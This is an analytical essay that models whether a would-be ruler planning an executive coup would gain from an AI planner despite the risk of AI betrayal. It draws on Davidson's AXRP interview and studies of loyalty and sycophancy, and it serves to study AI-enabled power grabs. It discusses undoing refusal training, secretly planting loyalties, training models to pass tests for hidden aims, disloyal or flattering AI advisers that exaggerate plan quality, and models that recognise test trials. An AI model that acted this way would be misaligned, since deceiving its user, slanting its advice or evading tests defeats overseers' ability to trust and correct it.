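Refusal is likely to affect the planning of a power grab more than its execution. Davidson told AXRP that it would be complicated to sell a government AI that couldn't help with an executive coup, because even a surveillance state consists of many narrowly defined tasks. A request to run a payroll or summarise reports may give a model no reason to refuse. But a president who wants a plan for staying in office illegally has to disclose that aim, because otherwise the model would be advising her on a different problem. If the rules against helping her work, they push her towards using human planners.

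The rules would also give her opponents an advantage, because a model that refuses to help her evade the court can still help the court defend itself. She would then have human planners against AI-advised opponents, which gives her an 8% chance of success in the toy model with little luck (the last row of the table).

An open-weight model could weaken this protection. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training. Suppose such a model adds 1.5 to the president's skill, while her opponents' closed model adds 2 to theirs. Her chance rises from 8% to 36%, enough for her to make the attempt. If the open-weight model adds only 1, her chance is 24%, just below the point at which she would act. So how well refusal protects against a power grab may depend on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at political planning, which nobody has measured.

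A few people could have access to a more capable model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Davidson and colleagues report that employees of AI companies use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. If companies restrict this access, chief executives could demand an exemption by arguing that the models would make them more productive, and heads of state could cite national security. Davidson and colleagues therefore want these models secured well enough to keep out a company's own senior executives.

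Someone could also change the rules or train a model to ignore them. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly. That is reasonable, but it also means that whoever controls the amendments could remove the rule against helping Anthropic seize power. A writer in Lawfare makes the related criticism that constitutions normally protect people by limiting their rulers' power, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this.

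Secretly changing a model would take technical staff. Davidson told AXRP that the people who run the last stages of training, which shape a model's personality and goals, are probably best placed to do it. They would be even better placed if they worked with the people who test for hidden aims, or if they could see the tests and train the model to pass them, so he suggested keeping the two teams' work separate.

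The president does not work at an AI company, so she would need someone there to give her an unrestricted model. That person would know what she was planning and could expose her, like any other confidant. They could also make the model loyal to themselves before handing it over.

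## How large the advantage must be

A short calculation shows how large the fictional president's strategic advantage would have to be to offset the added risk of relying on an AI planner. All its inputs are invented, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. One author of the vizier model warned in The Moscow Times about toy models, and that warning applies here too.

### When only success counts

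Let h be the president's chance of success with human planners, a her chance with a loyal AI planner, and m the added chance that the AI planner betrays her. Assume for now that betrayal always ruins the attempt and that she cares only about succeeding. With an AI planner she succeeds if it is loyal and the plan works, which has a probability of (1 − m) × a. AI planning pays when this is greater than h, or equivalently when

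a > h / (1 − m).

The break-even edge is that threshold minus h, or h × m / (1 − m). The table shows three cases in which the added risk of betrayal is 5%.

| Chance with human planners (h) | Chance needed with a loyal AI planner (a) | Break-even edge | Added risk that cancels the benefit of a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.3 points | 95% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 2.6 points | 50% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 10% |

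An adviser's betrayal changes the outcome only if the plotter would otherwise have succeeded. This is rarely the case for a plotter who would fail 95 times in 100, but almost every betrayal turns success into failure for one who would succeed 90 times in 100. The last column follows from the fact that a can't exceed 100%, so no advantage is large enough once m is greater than 1 − h.

On this measure, AI advice matters most to people with poor prospects and least to a well-placed incumbent, such as the head of state in Davidson's robot-army story. If his obvious strategy already gives him a 90% chance of success, a flawless planner could add only 10 percentage points, and a 10% risk of betrayal would cancel that gain.

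An advantage can be worth its risk without being large enough to prompt a power grab. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 6% is worth an added risk of up to 17%, but hardly anyone would attempt a power grab at 6%. The president won't act below 25%. If she started at 5%, she would need an AI planner that raised her chance to 26.3% before allowing for a 5% risk of betrayal. That is an advantage of about 21 points, whereas 0.3 points would be enough to offset the risk of betrayal.

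The formula also assumes that she has no chance of success if her adviser is disloyal. An adviser that slants its advice, like the one that wanted a later vote, might leave her with half her usual chance. At h = 50% and m = 5%, the AI planner would then need to give her only a 51.3% chance of success.

### When betrayal is worse than failure

A president might consider betrayal by an AI system worse than any other failure, but the simple formula treats them as equally bad. If her plan fails in some other way, she goes to prison in a country that still has courts and elections, and her allies may one day get her out. It may be impossible for anyone to take power back from an AI system that has seized it.

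Suppose that success is worth 1 to her, failure −1, betrayal −10 and not trying 0. Human planners are then worth h − (1 − h), or 2h − 1. An AI planner is worth

(1 − m) × (2a − 1) − 10m.

At h = 50%, human planners are worth 0. With m = 5%, the AI planner is worth more than 0 only if a exceeds about 76%. To break even, the AI planner therefore needs an advantage of about 26 points, ten times what it needed when only success counted.

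The next table shows how high her chance of success with a loyal AI planner must be, depending on how bad she thinks betrayal would be. Her chance with human planners is 50% throughout.

| Harm from betrayal, if failure is 1 | Added risk 0.5% | Added risk 5% | Added risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 52.6% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 63.2% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 76.3% | No planner is good enough |
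| 20 | 55.0% | No planner is good enough | No planner is good enough |

The top row gives the same results as the simple formula. A ruler needs only a small advantage if they think losing to an AI is no worse than losing to a court, but may need more than any planner could provide if they dread losing to an AI.

These losses also change who benefits from AI advice. A plotter with a 5% chance on a human plan would rather not try, so an AI planner helps only if it makes trying worthwhile. With m = 5% and betrayal at −10, that again takes a 76% chance of success, an edge of 71 points. Anyone whose human planners offer more than a 72.5% chance should refuse even a perfect AI planner. AI advice therefore helps people with poor prospects most when they have little to lose by trying. One example is a ruler who expects to go to prison as soon as she leaves office, since she loses 1 whether she fails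 or doesn't try. If human planners gave her a 5% chance, she would switch to an AI planner that offered 29%.

A ruler's past actions can affect how much she has to lose. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a ruler who represses opponents to reduce the threat they pose. Repression also raises the stakes for the ruler, and they find that higher stakes make her care more about subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence. They use this to explain disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

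The calculation here partly supports this. If past repression makes both failure and betrayal five times as bad for the president, and she can no longer back out, an AI planner has to offer her a 92% chance of success, instead of 76%, to beat human planners who offer 50%. But if failure becomes five times as bad and betrayal stays at −10, the figure falls to 57%, because she now has so much to fear from ordinary failure. So repression could make a ruler either more or less willing to gamble on an AI planner. It also lowers h by filling her staff with loyal but mediocre people.

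### Why only the added risk counts

The formula includes only the risk that comes from having AI do the planning. Dangers that the president would face with either AI or human planners don't help her choose between them.

For example, suppose that AI runs her army and has a 10% chance of betraying her whoever makes the plan. Her chance of success is 0.9 × h with human planners and 0.9 × (1 − m) × a with an AI planner, so the 0.9 cancels when the two are compared. It also cancels in the version with costs, as long as both betrayals would be equally harmful. The 10% still affects whether she should attempt a power grab at all.

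If the total risk of betrayal is r with human planners and R with an AI planner, the added risk is

m = (R − r) / (1 − r).

An AI adviser with a 10% chance of disloyalty can therefore add anywhere from no risk of betrayal to almost 10%. If it shares a model with the army's AI, so that both would betray the president or neither would, m is zero, and she should take any advice that is better than her confidants'. If AI otherwise does only payroll and translation, which she can test and which give it little chance to harm her, r is close to zero and m is close to 10%. At h = 50%, the adviser must then give her a 55.6% chance of success if it is loyal, assuming betrayal is no worse than failure. If betrayal is ten times worse, she should refuse the adviser even if its plans would be certain to succeed when it is loyal.

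### A one-in-twenty risk

In the AXRP interview, Filan and Davidson disagreed about whether a one-in-twenty chance that the AI had a hidden agenda would deter the head of an AI lab from a coup. This disagreement is also about added risk. Filan argued that a lab head who manages to give an AI a secret loyalty has shown that AI can hide its aims, and should wonder whether it is hiding others.

Davidson replied that a company that had released the model would already be running such a risk, perhaps 5% or 0.5%, so what matters is how much a secret loyalty would add to it. He admitted that he hadn't thought this through, and that training an AI in many kinds of deception might make it more dangerous. But he didn't see why teaching an AI how to deceive would also give it aims of its own.

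Filan thought that success in planting a loyalty was at least some evidence that the AI might already have had one. He thought it mattered more that the plot would also spread the AI further than the company had planned. Davidson said this was a good point he hadn't considered. A plotter would want to get the AI into the armed forces quickly, because a coup would be much less likely to work if half the military ran on a rival company's systems. Filan then conceded that if a company was already deploying its AI everywhere, a coup might mean deploying only 20% more.

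The advantage needed depends heavily on what the chief would otherwise have done. In this example, success is again worth 1, failure −1 and an AI takeover −10, and the alternative is not attempting a coup.

| Risk of AI takeover without the plot | Risk with the plot | Chance of success needed if the AI is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 78% |

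The top row is Filan's original argument, in which all the risk comes from the plot. The second row is Davidson's reply, in which the plot adds no risk. The third row applies if 20% more deployment means 20% more risk, in which case the chief should be only slightly more cautious than Davidson suggested. But if the company would otherwise have kept its AI out of the army, the plot could easily double the risk. Filan's conclusion then holds, even though the chief had accepted a 5% risk before.

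Davidson is right that a one-in-twenty risk doesn't deter anyone who is already running that risk. The fictional president is closer to Filan's case as long as her AI only does desk work, and moves closer to Davidson's with each ministry or weapon she puts under its control.

### Better planners are not automatically safer

The evidence so far suggests that the president has to judge an AI planner's ability and loyalty separately, because a better planner isn't necessarily a more loyal one. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports experiments in training AI agents to protect the interests of the person they act for when the other side has different information. Training that improved the agents' mathematics and understanding of stories produced no comparable gain in loyalty. Training aimed at loyalty improved their loyalty without making them worse at mathematics or understanding stories.

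The second result differs from the vizier model, in which a more able human adviser is more tempted to switch sides. If it held for political planning, a ruler could have an AI adviser that was both very capable and very loyal. But *Loyal Agents* treats loyalty mostly as controlling information when dealing with a counterparty. An agent can guard its user's secrets well and still pursue its own aims once it has the chance to take power. The experiments also suggest that loyalty holds up better when agents train against many kinds of opponent, and it would be hard to create a variety of realistic coup scenarios for training.

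On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave a reason to think m could be low when AI first becomes useful to a plotter. He strongly expects people to be able to plant a secret loyalty before AI can hide aims it picked up by accident. An AI working alone has to guess what tests it will face and when to act, but a huge number of AI researchers can work out how to train an AI with a planted loyalty to pass the tests.

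But an early system may also be a weaker planner. Suppose one gives the president a 60% chance of success if it doesn't betray her, with a 1% risk of betrayal, and a later one gives her 80% with a 20% risk. Her overall chance of success is higher with the later system, at 64% against 59%. But if success is worth 1 to her, failure −1 and betrayal −10, the early system is worth about 0.1 and the later one about −1.5. A cautious plotter would therefore act early with the weaker system, while one who cared only about the chance of success would wait for the later one.

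### Subtracting the confidants' own risk

So far the calculation has assumed that the president's chief of staff and lawyer are perfectly loyal. If they might betray her, the risk that the AI adviser betrays her has to be compared with the risk that they do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one of them betrays her, that each is equally likely to do so, and that they decide independently. Suppose also that the AI adviser has a 5% chance of betraying her, that a human plan has a 50% chance of success if everyone stays loyal, and that any betrayal makes the power grab fail.

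| Who knows the plan | Total risk of betrayal | Chance needed with a loyal AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5% | 42.1% |
| AI and one confidant | 15% | 47.1% |
| AI and both confidants | 24% | 52.6% |

If the AI replaces both confidants, it can be the better choice even if it plans worse than they do, because m is negative and so is the break-even edge. If the president keeps both of them to check the AI's plans, she bears their risk as well as the AI's and again needs 52.6%. If she lets them go, she may lose the officials' support they bring, and she would lose her best protection against a misleading plan. The table doesn't include these losses.

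A confidant's betrayal may be less harmful than an AI's, which makes replacing confidants with an AI less attractive. If the chief of staff goes to the press, the president's attempt fails, at a cost of 1. Suppose a stronger president's human planners offer an 80% chance of success if they stay loyal. If they were certain to stay loyal, no AI planner with a 5% risk of a betrayal that costs 10 could be worth using. If they had a 20% chance of exposing her, replacing them with such an AI would be worthwhile, but only if it offered at least a 91% chance of success if it stayed loyal.

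The vizier model suggests that more capable confidants are riskier, as does Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model, according to an American Economic Association abstract. The best strategist may therefore not be the ruler's best human option. Suppose that a brilliant lawyer offers the president a 60% chance of success but has a 25% chance of betraying her, while a mediocre one offers 50% and has a 5% chance. Allowing for betrayal, her overall chance of success is 45% with the brilliant lawyer and 47.5% with the mediocre one. An AI planner with a 5% risk of betrayal then has to beat the mediocre lawyer, which it does if it offers more than a 50% chance of success.

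An AI planner could give a particular ruler an advantage even if it were clearly worse than the best political strategists in the country, because it could still be the best planner that ruler could safely use.

### What the ruler believes and what is true

The president must decide based on her estimate of the risk, but the outcome depends on the actual risk. Davidson told AXRP that a president might give a robot army to misaligned AI by mistake, which could happen if she underestimated the risk. Davidson and colleagues add that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned.

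Suppose human planners offer the president a 50% chance of success, and an AI planner offers 60% if it is loyal. She puts the added risk of betrayal at 0.5%. Even if betrayal costs 10, she needs only a 52.5% chance of success from a loyal AI to prefer it, so she accepts. If the real risk of betrayal is 30%, she has a 42% chance of success, a 28% chance of ordinary failure and a 30% chance of losing power to the AI. She would have done better with the human planners, but she couldn't have discovered this from her calculation because it relied on her 0.5% estimate.

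Misaligned AI deters a power grab only if would-be rulers recognise that it is misaligned. The analyst who cut the estimated risk by 40%, because every workable power grab needed an AI planner, assumed they always would. If they recognise it only half the time, misalignment deters 20% of attempts, and another 20% go ahead with an untrustworthy adviser.

Davidson concluded that solving alignment would make coups more likely mainly if people would otherwise have known that the problem was unsolved. If misaligned AI would have looked trustworthy anyway, a would-be ruler would attempt a coup either way, and alignment research would mostly change who ended up in control. Public evidence about how AI systems fail could therefore discourage some plotters even if it didn't make the systems safer. A reassuring but mistaken test result would encourage them.

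### Rivals and overconfidence

A ruler who fears that somebody else will act first may take a risk she would otherwise refuse. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' report imagined leaders responding to the danger of AI-enabled coups by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. Another replied that this was "just doing a coup before someone else does".

Fear of a rival lowers the value of doing nothing. If the president thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival will seize power unless she does, and that this would be as bad for her as failing, then not trying is worth −0.4 instead of 0. With a 5% risk of a betrayal with a value of −10, she needs only a 55% chance of success with an AI planner to make an attempt worthwhile, down from 76%. She may be wrong about the rival, and the rival may be making the same calculation about her.

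Rivals can also push her towards AI by using it themselves, since their better planning lowers h, her chance of success with human planners. If a is her chance with an AI planner, rearranging the simple formula gives (a − h) / a as the largest added risk worth accepting. In the toy model of skill and luck, when luck plays a large part, that limit is 18% if only she has an AI planner and 22% if her opponents have one too. When luck plays a small part, it rises from 46% to 84%, because human planners would leave her almost no chance against opponents with AI.

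Mistakes about her own prospects can push the president in either direction. If she thinks her confidants give her a 70% chance of success when the true figure is 50%, she will demand at least a 73.7% chance from an AI planner with a 5% risk, even on the simple formula. She will turn down help worth having, and may go ahead on a human plan that is much weaker than she thinks.

Overestimating the AI is harder to avoid. She can't observe *a*, and her main source for how good the plan is may be the AI that wrote it. Suppose it tells her 80% when the truth is 60%. With a 5% risk of a betrayal that would mean a loss of 10, the plan looks slightly better than her 50% human plan but is a good deal worse. A disloyal AI would have a reason to exaggerate, and one that had learned to please its user might do the same.

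Some evidence suggests that AI advice tends to favour the person who receives it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models advised on a research spending cut that would save a firm $75,000 in one quarter and help the chief executive's bonus. The models received a memo stating how much future value the firm would lose, from $70,000 to $400,000. Across 7,134 trials with six models, the advice favoured the chief executive at every level of loss, but the effect was statistically clear only up to 2.3 times the saving, or about $170,000. The effect was also smaller when the researchers included a seventh model, DeepSeek R1, which they had left out of the main analysis because its results went the other way.

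These models favoured the person they reported to by giving too little weight to later losses. An adviser that does this could encourage a president to start something that would ruin her in three years. *Loyalty Capture* tested recommendations about a budget, so it doesn't show that AI would also exaggerate her chance of success.

Overconfidence matters more when many people could attempt a power grab. Davidson told AXRP that very many people want more power, and that many of them will have a lot of control over AI by default. Suppose 20 people could try, the real risk makes it a bad bet for all of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of badly underestimating that risk. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. A comfortable life may deter the typical laboratory chief, as Filan argues, but that could still give little protection, because the attempt would come from the least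 cautious one.

### Which quantities anyone has estimated

Most of the terms in the calculation have no published estimate. The nearest figure for h is the success rate of recorded coup attempts, which is about one-half. That rate comes mostly from military coups that plotters already thought worth trying, so it is weak evidence about a gradual executive coup. There is no similar figure for a, because studies of forecasting and persuasion measure only parts of strategy. Nobody has estimated how often human confidants betray a plot, or how would-be rulers would compare losing power to an AI with losing it in the ordinary way.

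No one has estimated m either. Davidson told AXRP that he put the probability of an AI takeover at roughly 10%, but that figure can't be used for m because it includes takeovers that happen without any human plot and leaves out advisers that slant their advice without taking over. It also doesn't measure how much risk a ruler would add by taking advice from AI that she already uses for other work.

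Davidson gave the same rough figure, 10%, for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and called it "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would control extremely capable AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty in the AI, or that it would work, partly because they would have to be confident that the AI wasn't secretly misaligned. Two uncertain steps at 40% each would give 16%, which he treated as roughly the same as 10%. He wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or a head of state. None of the steps he listed depends on how much better AI plans than people do, so we can't infer from his estimate how large he thinks the strategic edge would be.

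To decide whether to use an AI planner, the president needs to estimate its risk of betrayal as well as its advantage. Suppose a loyal AI planner would raise her chance of success from 50% to 60%. If betrayal is no worse to her than failure, she should accept an added risk of betrayal of up to 17%. If it is ten times worse, the limit is 2%. To show by testing that the risk was below 2%, she would need about 150 realistic trials without a single betrayal, but a disloyal adviser that could recognise the trials would pass them all.
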